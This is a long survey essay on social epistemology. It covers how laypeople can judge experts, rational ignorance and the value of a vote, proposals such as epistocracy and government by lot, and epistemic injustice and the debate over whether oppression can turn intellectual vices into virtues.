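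- **Track record.** Her predictions have come true, preferably ones that outsiders can check.
- **Argument.** She can rebut her opponents' points and they can't rebut hers, which Goldman calls dialectical superiority.
- **Honesty.** She shares her data, declares her interests and withdraws claims that others have refuted.
- **Consensus.** Other experts agree with her. Goldman warns that their agreement adds nothing if they merely repeat what a guru tells them.

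In climate science, five kinds of evidence favour the mainstream view, and the philosopher Eric Winsberg thinks laypeople can easily see them without assessing the science itself. The scientists who hold the view have the credentials, and temperatures have risen with carbon dioxide as they predicted. Laypeople can read replies to each of the standard objections on the website Skeptical Science. When hackers published emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia in 2009, three inquiries found no scientific misconduct. The consensus also draws on many disciplines, whose researchers can catch one another's mistakes, and it has survived decades of well-funded attack.

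Levy thinks these philosophers are far too optimistic, because people can fake or blur every one of these signs. Opponents of climate science set up a "Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change", whose reports had the same format and sections as those of the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Drug companies worked with the publisher Elsevier to produce promotional material that looked like peer-reviewed journals. Predictions are often too technical for outsiders to check, and when temperatures do rise, sceptics say government scientists have tampered with the data. In debates, creationists have used the "Gish gallop", raising more objections than anyone has time to answer.

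Climate scientists and sceptics accuse each other of dishonesty, with scientists pointing to industry money and sceptics to research grants. Sceptics also dismissed the three inquiries into the emails as fraudulent. Even a consensus can look suspicious, since universities and journals could also produce one by shutting out dissenters. The medical profession really was slow to accept that bacteria cause stomach ulcers.

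Propagandists can deceive people without faking evidence, because good studies sometimes give misleading results by chance. In models by Cailin O'Connor and James Weatherall, propagandists who publicise only those studies can persuade policymakers of a falsehood while scientists converge on the truth.

Bad information environments can mislead educated people too. In the 1980s the soil scientist Edward Krug argued that natural processes, more than acid rain, were making soils acidic. Other scientists soon refuted him, but magazines and the television programme *60 Minutes* kept his claims in circulation. Naomi Oreskes, who later co-wrote *Merchants of Doubt*, the best-known history of this kind of deception, used his arguments in an earth science class at Dartmouth College in the early 1990s to teach "both sides" of the debate.

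Some signs of credibility are harder to fake than others, however. A handful of sceptics can copy the layout of an IPCC report, but they can't easily get the American Geophysical Union and the American Association for the Advancement of Science to agree with them. Someone who checks which large scientific bodies endorse a claim will usually judge it correctly. The check only helps people who trust those bodies, so it is more useful in a bubble than in an echo chamber.

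### Levy against Cassam

*Social Virtue Epistemology* (Alfano, Klein and de Ridder 2022) includes an exchange between Levy and Cassam about how much of this judging laypeople should attempt. In *Vices of the Mind*, Cassam had urged people to answer conspiracy theorists with reasons instead of just dismissing them. Levy thinks this is bad advice. He describes a book by Rex Fleming, who has a doctorate in atmospheric science and a reputable publisher. Fleming argues that the carbon dioxide theory of climate change fails because of an error about radiation in the upper atmosphere. Levy estimates that he would need thousands of hours of study to rebut this argument.

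Historical evidence is also hard to interpret. Naomi Wolf found the words "death recorded" in nineteenth-century court records and took them to mean that judges had sentenced men to die for sodomy, but judges used the phrase for death sentences that would not be carried out. Neither her Oxford doctoral examiners nor a prominent human rights lawyer noticed the mistake. Levy concludes that laypeople should often be dogmatic and ignore evidence against what they have learned from a good authority, unless that evidence comes from a source of the same standing.

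Cassam replies that this rule would oblige him to listen to the Holocaust denier David Irving. Irving wrote several well-regarded books on the Second World War, whereas Cassam first learned about the Holocaust from schoolteachers, documentaries and films. Cassam rejects Irving's claims because a British court, advised by the historian Richard Evans, found that Irving had deliberately distorted the evidence. Cassam says he is not being dogmatic, because he has a reason. Levy answers that the verdict is evidence about Irving, not about the Holocaust, and that relying on it without weighing Irving's arguments is what he means by dogmatism.

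So far they disagree mostly about a word, because both would let a layperson rely on the court. Levy can also account for the schoolteachers, since he thinks a teacher gets her authority from the historians whose findings she passes on.

Cassam and Levy disagree about whether laypeople can go further and judge the arguments themselves. Cassam says that nobody needs a physics degree to see that al-Qaeda carried out the September 11 attacks, and that if citizens leave such matters to experts, the public will put up no resistance to people like Irving. Levy predicts that if educated readers saw a sophisticated conspiracy theorist's case next to the case for the truth, on a subject new to them, they would do no better than chance at picking the right one. This prediction is untested, and even if it is correct, it counts against only half of Cassam's advice, because he also tells people to look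 up who is making the argument. Anyone who looks up Irving will find the court's verdict against him. Levy's examples give good reason to doubt that laypeople can refute technical arguments, but they don't undermine the advice to check the source, at least for people who trust the courts.

### Useful habits and rational ones

Simpson and Handfield agree with Levy that cleaning up the information environment does more good than teaching critical thinking, but they object to his claim that people who defer to bad sources are rational. They think he confuses habits that are useful to a group with habits that are rational for a person. Levy's book describes how human cultures have flourished because people copy one another's techniques without understanding them. Simpson and Handfield argue that even if copying is useful overall, that doesn't make a particular act of copying rational. They add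 that copying isn't always useful. Nineteenth-century explorers relied on other people's knowledge of navigation, yet they ignored local people's advice about food that could have saved their lives.

Levy (2025), in *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism*, replies that deference is rational because testimony is evidence, whether or not it leads to the truth. For most of history, people who trusted medical authorities were probably rational, although their trust did not bring them closer to the truth about treatments. This answers the charge that Levy equates rationality with success, since he accepts that a rational patient can end up with a useless remedy. *Bad Beliefs* had already described the processes behind bad beliefs as responding "appropriately to evidence, as evidence".

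The critics' other example is harder for him to answer. A cult leader announces the date the world will end. When the date passes, he invents a reason why the end will come a year later. A worried follower asks a credible outsider, who tells her that she has joined a cult. Both the leader and the outsider seem to be authorities, so telling her to defer to authority doesn't help. Simpson and Handfield think she should notice that the leader is making excuses and stop believing him.

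Levy denies that he ever recommended uncritical deference. He says people already weigh a speaker's competence, motives and plausibility, and learn to do so as they grow up. For example, a candidate's position on the ballot paper makes a significant difference only to voters who know nothing else about the candidates. But he rejects the rule that people should distrust anyone who seems to be explaining away a failure. Climate sceptics accuse scientists of this when they claim that cold winters led scientists to replace the term "global warming" with "climate change". Levy thinks a layperson who believes she has caught the experts in a mistake should usually assume that the mistake is hers, and should consult other experts before deciding otherwise.

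This is good advice about climate science, but it leaves the cult follower stuck, because she doesn't know whose expertise is real. Levy also has difficulty with QAnon, a conspiracy theory about satanic child abuse at the top of the American government. He grants that people should see how thin the evidence is, and suggests that many who profess the theory don't believe it and are trolling, showing support for their side or having fun. That may well be true of many, but the sincere believers are still a problem for him. If they should have seen through the theory, their sources are not the only thing at fault, and Cassam could call them gullible.

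In his replies to other critics, Levy accepts that, on his view, having reliable sources is a matter of luck, and that even white supremacy can be rational for people who hear it from every authority they know and meet its victims only as servants. His position is consistent, but it gives people no way to find out for themselves whether their sources are reliable.

### Who would clean up?

The case for repairing the environment doesn't depend on settling this dispute. As Worsnip points out, calling people irrational may be useless even if it is true, and better sources would help them either way. Levy wants to make it harder for people without expertise to look like experts. According to Macquarie University's *New book upends thinking on why people have 'bad beliefs'*, he also recommends "pre-bunking", which means warning people about a false claim before they meet it and explaining what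 is wrong with it. Echo chambers use much the same technique, telling members in advance what outsiders will say and why it is wrong, so its value depends on who uses it.

Somebody therefore has to decide which sources deserve trust. Simpson and Handfield argue that whoever does this can't simply defer to authorities, because they must check those authorities for bias, conflicts of interest and faulty methods. Levy agrees that a community needs dissent as well as deference, but he wants experts to dissent only within their narrow fields. That restriction suits a climatologist reviewing a paper on climate, but Simpson and Handfield's objection still holds because it doesn't help an official who must choose between rival institutes in a dozen subjects.

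The information environment also needs people with good judgement to look after it. Steven Bland, another contributor to Alfano and colleagues' edited volume, suggests teaching people to choose their online surroundings well, so that they don't have to be so discerning about each thing they read. Harris, in *Social virtue epistemology and epistemic exactingness*, also looks for a middle way between holding only the individual or only the environment responsible.

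Governments are an obvious choice to clean up the information environment, but a government can change hands. In 2025 Levy described a "hostile takeover" of the US Department of Health and Human Services by people whose views are far from the scientific consensus. If the department had held the power to certify reliable sources, those people would have inherited that power. Universities have the expertise, but many Republicans distrust them. Levy admits that he neglected the question of who should design the changes he recommends, and now wants a wider range of people to take part. He is also "deeply pessimistic" about how much any clean-up can achieve against polluters who fight back.

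His most promising suggestion is to enlist people whom the doubters already trust. He told Macquarie University that conservative Republicans would do more good by saying that vaccines work and climate change is real than an expert would by explaining the science. But politicians have reasons to keep quiet. After Bob Inglis endorsed climate science, he lost his party's backing and then his seat.

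## Why citizens have little reason to be well informed

Bob Inglis lost his seat partly because of his views on the climate. A voter in his district who was wrong about the climate lost nothing by it, because her single vote had almost no chance of changing who represented her, let alone the climate. Anthony Downs built a theory on this fact in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). He argued that most citizens stay ignorant of politics because learning about it would take more time and effort than it is worth to them. Economists call this rational ignorance. The theory doesn't depend on citizens having intellectual vices or on their sources being polluted. The economist Bryan Caplan, the legal scholar Ilya Somin and the philosopher Jason Brennan have since used it, or versions of it, to argue that voters should have less to decide.

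### What voters know

Pollsters have quizzed Americans about politics for decades, and the results are poor. Caplan's *Economists Versus the Public on Economic Policy* reprints figures from a 1996 textbook, in which 94 per cent of adults knew that a president's term lasts four years and 89 per cent could name their governor. Only 52 per cent knew that each state has two US senators, and 28 per cent could name one of their own state senators. Hannon and Woodard cite a 2012 Pew poll in which 53 per cent linked the Republicans with smaller government, when random guessing between the two parties would have produced 50 per cent. Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter collected more than 2,000 quiz questions and found only 13 per cent that at least three-quarters of respondents could answer.

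These figures are old, but they are probably still roughly accurate. Somin, whom Hannon and Edenberg quote, finds that the level of ignorance has stayed fairly stable even as schooling expanded and information became easier to get.

Some political scientists, including Samuel Popkin and Arthur Lupia, think such quizzes make voters look less competent than they are. Someone who can't name the secretary of state may still vote sensibly by following a party label. But this works only if she knows roughly what the party stands for, and the 2012 poll suggests that many people don't. In an experiment described by LSE (2014), researchers told some respondents the parties' positions. Those respondents moved towards the Democrats and away from the Republicans, and the people who had known least moved most. If party labels had already been guiding them well, the information should have made little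 difference. However, the experiment measured attitudes to the parties, not votes.

Quizzes can also exaggerate how far the two parties' supporters disagree about facts. Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2025) found that commercial surveys often word their questions in ways that encourage guessing, and that partisans tend to guess in their own side's favour. When the researchers removed those features, the partisan gap shrank by about 40 per cent. Many people who look misinformed in such surveys may therefore not know the answer.

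An article in The Political Quarterly questions a different inference, that voters are ignorant because they accept falsehoods. Suppose a voter believes that her senator took $90,000 in bribes when he really took $60,000. Her belief is false, but she still knows the most important thing about him, which is that he took bribes.

### What an informed vote is worth

In Caplan's example of rational ignorance, an hour spent reading politicians' voting records would let you switch to a candidate whose policies are worth $100 more to you. The switch makes a difference only if your vote decides the election, so the hour is worth only $100 multiplied by the chance of that happening.

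*What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) used state forecasts from the week before the 2008 US presidential election to estimate the chance that a single vote would decide it. For each state, the estimate multiplies the probability that a candidate would need the state to win the electoral college by the probability that the state's vote would then be tied. The chance was 1 in 60 million for the average American voter and about 1 in 10 million for voters in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado.

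If a voter would gain $10,000 from the better candidate winning, which is a generous figure, and has a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election, her vote is worth about a sixtieth of a cent to her. That is less than the value of even a minute spent reading about the candidates. But if she cares about everyone in the country, and the better candidate would bring a benefit of $1,000 to each of 330 million people, the total benefit is $330 billion and her vote is worth $5,500.

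| What the better candidate would bring | Value of an average vote (1 in 60 million) | Value of a vote in the closest states (1 in 10 million) |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 to the voter | a sixtieth of a cent | a tenth of a cent |
| $1,000 to each of 330 million people | $5,500 | $33,000 |

The selfish calculation assumes that the voter counts only her own gains, and that her vote has no value unless it changes the winner. The altruistic calculation assumes that a stranger's dollar matters to her as much as her own. If it matters a thousandth as much, the expected value of her vote falls from $5,500 to $5.50. The altruistic calculation also assumes that one candidate is better for people by $1,000 a head, and that she knows which one. If she votes for the worse candidate, her vote does $5,500 of expected harm.

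Both calculations estimate the value of the vote, and the information is worth less than that. Suppose that some reading would raise a voter's chance of picking the better candidate from 60 to 70 per cent. A helpful vote becomes ten percentage points more likely and a harmful one ten points less likely, so the reading is worth a fifth of the value of the vote. For the altruist, that is a fifth of $5,500, or $1,100, which would still justify several evenings of reading, but for the selfish voter it is a three-hundredth of a cent.

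An informed vote can be worthwhile even in a large electorate. *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (Gelman, 2024) discusses a short proof by the philosopher Toby Ord. The proof assumes that one vote share is the most likely and that others become less likely on either side of it. The underdog's chance of winning, *p*, is spread over the half of all possible results in which the underdog wins. A tie is closer to the most likely result than any of these, so it is at least as likely as their average. With *n* voters, the chance of casting the deciding vote is therefore at least about 2*p*/*n*. The benefit to society grows with the number of people while the chance of deciding shrinks, so the two effects roughly cancel out. Ord concludes that voting does good on balance when the better candidate's value to the average citizen exceeds what the voter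 gives up by voting.

The proof covers elections decided by a simple majority, so it doesn't apply directly to American presidential elections, where a voter in a safe state may have almost no chance of affecting the result. Gelman defends voting as a rational way to help others only when the stakes are high and the race is close. He doesn't think such calculations are why most people vote.

The theory of rational ignorance therefore depends on how selfish citizens are, as well as on how many there are. Turnout is hard to explain if they are purely selfish, because millions of people vote even though a trip to the polling station also costs more than a sixtieth of a cent. Perhaps a sense of duty is strong enough to make them vote but too weak to make them study politics. Voting takes about an hour, while following politics takes many evenings, and neighbours can't see who has done it.

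### Comfortable errors

Many voters are very sure of their political views, although a person who has decided that politics isn't worth studying ought to be unsure. Caplan (2001), in *Rational Ignorance versus Rational Irrationality*, argues that rational ignorance explains why people know little about politics, but not why they are so certain of their views or why their mistakes tend in the same direction. He proposes that people also benefit from holding mistaken beliefs.

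In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), Caplan starts from the observation that some beliefs are more pleasant to hold than others. Former communists described giving up their faith as agony, and Arthur Koestler called it "emotional harakiri". False beliefs also differ in how much they harm the believer. Believing that one can fly is dangerous, while believing that the earth began in 4004 BC has little effect on daily life. Caplan treats irrationality as a good that people consume more of when it harms them less. He calls this rational irrationality. It differs from rational ignorance in that people avoid the truth rather than simply tire of looking for it.

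Caplan gives the example of a nationalist who likes to believe that foreign goods are overpriced junk. This belief harms him when it leads him to buy a worse product because it was made at home. But voting for a tariff because of the same belief does him no harm unless his vote decides the election. If millions of others vote the same way, they may all pay higher prices. Caplan compares this with air pollution. A driver's own fumes might bother him so little that he would pay only a tenth of a cent to be rid of them, but if they bother a million people that much, the total damage is $1,000.

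Caplan's main evidence is a 1996 survey that asked 250 economists and 1,510 other Americans the same questions. The two groups differed significantly on 34 of 37 questions. Supply and demand explained that year's rise in oil prices according to 89 per cent of the economists, but only 26 per cent of the public. The public was also more hostile to foreign trade, more worried about lost jobs and gloomier about living standards. Critics suspected that the economists were defending their own interests or conservative politics, but the gap remained when Caplan allowed for income, job security, party and ideology. The public's errors matter because they lean in the same direction, whereas random errors could cancel out across a large electorate.

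Jeffrey Friedman, a political theorist, thinks Caplan has mistaken ignorance for irrationality. In Cato Unbound's *Irrationality, or Just Plain Ignorance?* (2006), he complains that economists treat people who disagree with them as if those people secretly knew better. If economic arguments are unfamiliar and hard to follow, people can fail to accept them without having a motive. A woman who sees a factory close after a trade deal sees the damage, but the jobs that trade created may be in another state and have no obvious connection with the deal. Her neighbours saw the same factory close, so they make the same mistake.

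Caplan replies to this kind of objection that people gain from trade every time they buy something, so they must have evidence that it benefits both sides. But people don't learn how a tariff affects employment by buying bread. His theory also has difficulty explaining the public's gloom about living standards, because the belief that life is getting worse doesn't seem comforting. The survey shows that the public's economic errors are systematic, but it doesn't show that people prefer them. His theory is more convincing about beliefs that flatter the believer, such as that one's own party never cheats.

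### Can a useful failing be a vice?

If Caplan is right, the nationalist voter can enjoy a pleasant belief without being any worse off for it. Holding the belief is rational as a way of getting what he wants, but irrational as a response to the evidence. This leaves open whether others may criticise him.

On Cassam's definition, a trait can be an epistemic vice without harming the person who has it, because it need only obstruct knowledge and merit criticism. We criticise drivers who pollute even though they hardly notice their own fumes. A careless vote also affects other people, and if we count the effects on everyone, as an altruist would, it may do them thousands of dollars of expected harm.

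Caplan's theory also gives critics a reason to think that the nationalist could do better. Cassam holds people responsible for a vice if they can change it. According to Caplan, people reason more carefully when they have more to lose from a mistake, so the nationalist who reasons carelessly about tariffs would reason carefully about a mortgage. On this view, he can reason carefully about tariffs but doesn't. If Friedman is right that such people are merely ignorant, this criticism fails.

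Ignorance on its own is easier to excuse. A nurse who spends her evenings with her children instead of studying the federal budget has made a sensible choice, and she needn't be dogmatic or careless about truth. She can follow a source she has reason to trust, or leave the decision to others. Some citizens seem to leave it to others. *Do Voters Trust Other Voters?* (McMurray, 2025) finds in decades of American election surveys that people with better-informed peers are more likely to abstain. McMurray takes this as a sign that they recognise they might be wrong and trust others to choose well. People with well-informed peers may differ in other ways too, so the pattern is only suggestive.

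The philosopher Robert Talisse describes voting as a duty that people fulfil responsibly only after taking steps to inform themselves. Hannon (2020), in *Why no vote is deplorable*, considers the demand for "rational" or "educated" votes undemocratic. His objection is strongest against people who would make the right to vote depend on meeting that demand. Someone with the right to vote can still deserve criticism for how she made up her mind, just as someone with the right to free speech can say foolish things.

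### Better-informed partisans

John Stuart Mill hoped that education and more freely available information would produce an informed electorate. Somin thinks this hope has failed because people were unwilling to spend time on information, not because they lacked it. A new website or civics leaflet doesn't change what an informed vote is worth to the person casting it.

Michael Hannon also worries, in his textbook with Woodard, that the people who know most about politics tend to be its keenest fans. Strong Democrats and Republicans learn the names of committee chairs for the same reason football supporters learn the names of reserve players. They are also the most inclined to judge evidence by whether it helps their side. Some experiments on motivated reasoning suggest the same, although researchers dispute how robust the findings are. A voter who scores well on a political quiz may therefore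 be a worse judge of a scandal in her own party than a neighbour who scores badly.

This doesn't show that learning makes people partisan. Hannon also says that much of the influence runs the other way, because people who care about a party go on to read about politics. A civics course for people who don't care might inform them without making them partisan. In the experiment LSE described, facts about the parties did change the views of people who had known little. Caplan's survey is also somewhat encouraging. The most educated members of the public disagreed with economists, but the gap was only 77 per cent as large as for people with an average education.

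Hannon's argument counts more strongly against the idea that a quiz can pick out good voters. Knowing the facts and weighing them fairly are different abilities, and a test of knowledge may favour people who are bad at weighing facts fairly.

### Giving voters less to decide

Somin would limit the harm voters can do, rather than try to change them, by shrinking the central government and moving many of its decisions to states and towns. Someone choosing where to live knows her choice will take effect, so she has good reason to learn about schools and taxes. Caplan similarly suggests that society should rely more on markets if people are more rational as shoppers than as voters.

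The best objection is that moving house solves only some problems, and only for some people. A family that can't afford to leave gains little from a better-run state next door, and nobody can escape climate change by moving. Local politicians also escape notice more easily. In the 1996 figures, Americans were about three times as likely to know their governor's name as a state senator's. Voters who can't leave might therefore have less control over a local government than over a national one.

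### Should those who know more rule?

Plato compared a democracy to a ship on which the sailors flatter the owner and fight over the helm, though none of them can navigate. He wanted philosophers to rule. Rule by those who know is now called epistocracy, a term David Estlund coined while arguing against the idea. Brennan defends a milder kind in *Against Democracy* (2016). He argues that citizens have a right to a competent electorate because political decisions can send people to prison or to war. Voting could be limited to people who pass an exam, educated people could have extra votes, as Mill proposed, or a council of experts could veto bad laws.

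Estlund divides the case for epistocracy into three claims: that some political questions have correct answers, that some people know more of these answers than others, and that those who know more should have authority over those who know less. He is willing to grant the first two, though some scholars reject the second. Friedman, for example, doubts that social scientists know enough to avoid mistakes as bad as the voters'. Estlund rejects the third claim, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor may know what her patient should eat, but she can't order him to eat it. Estlund's reply to someone who claims power because of what they know is "you might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He thinks political power needs a justification that all reasonable people could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are.

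Brennan agrees that knowledge gives nobody a right to rule, but says he needs only the weaker claim that incompetent people should not have power over others. For example, a passenger can object to a drunk pilot without claiming that he should fly the plane himself.

This reply avoids the fallacy, but a state that excludes the incompetent still has to decide who they are. Reasonable people will disagree about that as much as about who the experts are, and whoever writes the exam will have an interest in the result. Officials in the American South used literacy tests for decades to keep Black citizens from voting. Even an honest exam would probably exclude more people from disadvantaged groups, and the remaining voters might know less about those groups' problems. If Hannon is right, the exam would also give more power to the most committed partisans. Brennan would need more than quiz scores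 to show that those who passed would govern better.

Under enlightened preference voting, which Brennan and the philosopher Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij have both recommended, everyone votes, takes a short quiz and gives details such as age, income and region. A statistical model then estimates how the public would have voted if it had been better informed. Suppose that, among young, poor voters in one region, 70 per cent of low scorers want a tariff but only 40 per cent of high scorers do. The model would treat the whole group as if 40 per cent wanted it.

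The method works only if high and low scorers differ in no relevant way except knowledge. If high scorers are also more partisan, as Hannon's argument suggests, the model will attribute some effects of partisanship to knowledge. Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring more about each voter, but they can't be sure they have measured everything that matters. Public trust is another difficulty. After the 2020 election, many people refused to believe a count of paper ballots, and they would have even less reason to accept a winner whom a model had chosen over the candidate with the most votes.

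### Government by lot

Other reformers want to give ordinary citizens a reason to learn. Claudio López-Guerra proposes an enfranchisement lottery, in which a random group of citizens studies the issues and then votes on everyone's behalf. Alexander Guerrero goes further and proposes "lottocracy", in which citizens chosen by lot learn about the issues and make the laws themselves.

Citizens chosen by lottery to sit in a legislative chamber would have more reason to be well informed. By Ord's formula, each member of a chamber of 300 has at least about a 1 in 300 chance of deciding an evenly balanced vote. For a member with a personal stake of $10,000 in the result, the vote then has an expected value of about $33 instead of a sixtieth of a cent. Members would also have time and staff to help them study. A random draw doesn't favour keen partisans either, unless they are more willing to accept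 a seat.

Hannon and Woodard worry that members chosen by lot would depend on whoever briefed them, which could let lobbyists or officials steer the chamber, and that separate assemblies might pass conflicting laws. The most serious objection is that members who never face re-election are less accountable to the public. Citizens who were not drawn must obey laws made by people they did not choose and cannot vote out. Supporters can reply that a voter who can't name her state senator makes little use of her power to remove him. But journalists and rival candidates watch him partly because she has that power, and they can tell her when to use it.

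## How social power shapes who is believed and what is known

A cleaner who is chosen by lot to sit in a legislature may know things about low-paid work that are in no briefing paper. The legislature benefits from her knowledge only if the other members believe her. The philosophers Miranda Fricker, Charles Mills, José Medina and Kristie Dotson argue that power affects whom people believe, and therefore what a society knows. They think people know least about the lives of those with little power, and that those with more power often benefit from this ignorance.

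### Testimonial and hermeneutical injustice

Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager, died in a racist attack in south-east London in 1993. His friend Duwayne Brooks told the police what he had seen. According to Kenway's *Epistemic injustice*, they discounted it because they did not consider a young Black man a credible witness. The official inquiry, quoted in Wikipedia's article *Epistemic injustice*, found that "nobody suggested that he should be used in searches of the area", although Brooks could have told the officers where to start looking.

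Fricker (2007) calls it testimonial injustice when a hearer's prejudice leads him to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. An officer who doubts a truthful witness only because her story is confused is mistaken, but he does not do her this injustice.

Fricker argues in *Silence and Institutional Prejudice* that citizens are not politically free unless they get a fair hearing when they contest wrongs done to them. She applies this to police forces, juries and complaints panels as well as to individuals. Her argument is relevant to Britain's Windrush scandal, in which officials disbelieved long-settled Caribbean migrants about their right to stay.

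In Fricker's account, the primary harm is the insult to someone's standing as a knower. *Technology Testimony and the Black Lives Matter Movement*, in The Philosopher, finds this less urgent than the material harms Fricker calls secondary, such as police violence. Smartphone videos of such violence may convince people who doubted the witnesses, but witnesses who are believed only when they have a video still have a credibility problem.

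Hermeneutical injustice occurs when a group lacks shared concepts for an important part of its experience because it has had too little say in shaping them. Before the 1970s, a woman whose boss kept groping her had no accepted name for this, and she might well have blamed herself. *Epistemic Hopelessness and Other Vices of Oppression* (Engelstad, 2025) describes how women compared such experiences in "consciousness-raising" groups, saw that the behaviour was driving women out of their jobs, and began to call it sexual harassment. Once it had a name, lawyers could argue that it was a form of discrimination, and in 1986 the US Supreme Court agreed.

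Dotson points out that marginalised people often have the concepts they need, but others refuse to use them, which she calls contributory injustice. Black drivers knew what "driving while Black" meant long before many officials would discuss it. She also describes speakers who censor themselves because they expect their audience to misunderstand. Black women, for example, may keep quiet about domestic violence if they fear that white listeners will take their accounts as proof that Black men are violent. The public then knows less about domestic violence, even though nobody has disbelieved a witness.

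### Ignorance that defends itself

The philosopher Charles Mills used the term white ignorance for ignorance that results from white domination and helps sustain it. He thought its causes were social rather than biological, and that a racially unequal society affects what people learn at school, whom they meet and which questions occur to them.

White people's mistaken beliefs about their advantages have changed over time, according to Mills in *Global White Ignorance*. They once justified these advantages by claiming to be a superior race, while today they generally deny having any or attribute them to hard work. He thought that two habits sustain this ignorance, doubting what nonwhite people say they know and excluding their concepts from accepted debate, both of which shut out the people best placed to correct it.

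The legal scholar James Whitman found that Nazi lawyers used American race law as a model for the Nuremberg Laws. He was puzzled that no American scholar had made the connection, since the archives were readily available. Discussing this with Ferner in an interview, Mills saw it as a second layer of white ignorance, in which people forget that their country once denied the facts about its racism. But historians miss things in archives for many reasons, so the example is only suggestive.

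McGoey (2024), in *Hierarchies of White Advantage and Reciprist Epistemology*, objects that Mills's concept of white ignorance treats white people as a single bloc and hides what poor people of different races have in common. Mills did allow that some white people escape it and some nonwhite people share it. But McGoey's second point still has force, because a white tenant and a Black tenant may both know things about their landlord that rich people of any race do not.

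Medina calls ignorance active when people maintain it through their own habits of resistance. Someone who merely overestimates foreign aid can look up the figure and correct himself. But a man who prides himself on not seeing race may treat any mention of racism as an offence, so he never hears the evidence and doesn't know he is missing it. In *Ignorance, Arrogance, and Privilege*, Tanesini quotes the British writer Reni Eddo-Lodge, who says of such listeners that "their eyes shut down and harden" when she speaks. Tanesini argues that arrogance, ignorance and privilege reinforce one another. For example, a man who never hears about his advantages can attribute his success to merit, which gives him another reason not to listen.

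Active ignorance is a problem for Levy's comparison with a tourist who has a doctored map, because the tourist would welcome a better map, while actively ignorant listeners do not welcome correction. They are more like Caplan's voters, who hold on to beliefs they enjoy. Mills and Medina add that the error often does the most harm to the people whose corrections these listeners ignore.

### Vices of the privileged, virtues of the oppressed

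In *The Epistemology of Resistance* (2013), Medina argues that privilege tends to make people arrogant, lazy and closed-minded in their thinking. They become arrogant because others treat them as authorities, so they seldom discover their mistakes. They become lazy about things they don't need to know, as men long were about housework. Knowing more might also be unpleasant, for instance if they learned that their comfort depends on other people's hardship. They become closed-minded because the world mostly works as they expect, so they have little reason to reconsider their views.

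Medina thinks oppression can have the opposite effects. People nobody treats as an authority are more likely to notice the limits of what they know. They may also have to be curious and open-minded, because their safety can depend on understanding people with power over them. For example, a live-in maid has to know the moods of an employer who can get by without knowing hers.

Engelstad relates this to standpoint epistemology, the view that oppressed people are better placed to understand their oppression. That view is trivial if it means only that people with different experiences know different things, and plainly false if it means that every woman automatically understands sexism. Medina avoids both problems by describing tendencies, which individuals can overcome or fail to live up to. A privileged person therefore can't excuse his ignorance by saying that someone in his position couldn't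 have known better.

Engelstad objects that oppression also damages character. She cites the psychologist John Jost, who reports that 40 to 50 per cent of members of disadvantaged groups, and sometimes more, show implicit bias against their own group. Many poor people, for example, implicitly rate the rich more favourably than the poor. Many disadvantaged people also hold beliefs that justify the existing order, perhaps because they are too tired to question it or find it less frightening to blame themselves. Tanesini, in *Intellectual Vices in Conditions of Oppression*, likewise argues that oppression helps produce servility and timidity as well as arrogance and narcissism.

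Engelstad adds epistemic hopelessness, a vice that she thinks only oppressed people are prone to. It is the sense that there is no point trying to understand one's situation. It differs from a considered judgement that the situation is hopeless, because someone who has given up inquiring never reaches a judgement. She counts it as a vice, even where it is an understandable response, because it can stop people from inquiring later, when inquiry might succeed.

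This evidence shows that hardship does not reliably make people open-minded, but it doesn't show that disadvantaged people are as closed-minded as the privileged. Implicit bias is different from refusing to listen, and a person's implicit bias score often changes from one test to the next. A poor person may also have accepted the existing order after careful thought. Nobody can infer from a group average that a particular woman is wrong about her own life. Using Jost's figures that way would repeat the injustice Fricker describes.

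Engelstad proposes that oppressed people gain their advantage mainly by working together. A single mother may blame herself for struggling until she meets others with the same problems and starts asking why nurseries cost so much. In a group, members need to explain less and run less risk when they challenge authority. If they mean to campaign, they also have a strong reason to get their facts right.

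Group polarisation is a danger here, because people who already agree can talk one another into more extreme views. Engelstad accepts that a group can become overconfident. But the women who named sexual harassment had to persuade judges and employers who had not taken part in their discussions, which gave these outsiders a chance to find mistakes.

### Can a vice become a virtue?

A woman in a dictatorship who refuses to watch the state broadcaster or discuss its claims with her neighbours would be closed-minded by Battaly's definition, which counts views that many people nearby believe as relevant options, even if they are unlikely to be true. Yet she probably has more true beliefs than she would if she listened. Battaly and the philosopher Ian James Kidd conclude that a trait can be a virtue in some circumstances and a vice in others, a view known as normative contextualism.

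Tanesini (2025), in *Non-Idealised Virtue Epistemology as Particularist Virtue Theory*, discusses several cases that seem to support the claim that oppression can turn vices into virtues. One standard account treats vanity as an excessive concern with how others see us. Nancy Daukas replies that members of oppressed groups may have to watch how others see them to stay safe. Battaly's example is the followers of William Lloyd Garrison, who campaigned without violence for the immediate abolition of American slavery. Their contemporaries called them fanatics. Battaly agrees, but thinks their fanaticism was a virtue. Medina doesn't claim that oppression can turn vices into virtues.

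Tanesini keeps the traditional view that closed-mindedness is always a bad trait. She distinguishes what someone does from how they do it and from what kind of person they are. A man who saves a drowning swimmer without noticing the danger does a courageous thing, but he doesn't act from courage and may otherwise be a coward. Similarly, someone can do what a closed-minded person would do without being closed-minded.

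Her example is Sanjay, whose correct views match the experts' but who can't rebut other people's clever arguments for falsehoods. The open-minded response would be to doubt his views, but he would then lose true beliefs. Tanesini thinks that an open-minded person needs the wisdom to see when a situation doesn't call for open-mindedness, just as an honest person may lie to a criminal looking for his victim. She adds that Sanjay might regret having to ignore the arguments, which makes sense if closed-mindedness is a bad trait, but not if it is neutral.

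Tanesini's answer works for people who can tell when listening will mislead them. The woman in the dictatorship may not be able to, so she ignores everything the broadcaster says, even accurate flood warnings. Her closed-mindedness is then a settled habit, though it may still do her more good than harm. Battaly can call this habit a virtue, while Tanesini can call it a flaw that happens to be useful. Tanesini's description fits better if the regime falls, the broadcaster becomes reliable and the woman still won't watch, because it lets us say that years of propaganda damaged her even while the habit protected her. Monypenny wants to keep a form of contextualism but sees a related problem, since the view implies that some virtues hinder people from developing others. She proposes judging traits on two levels to make this consistent.

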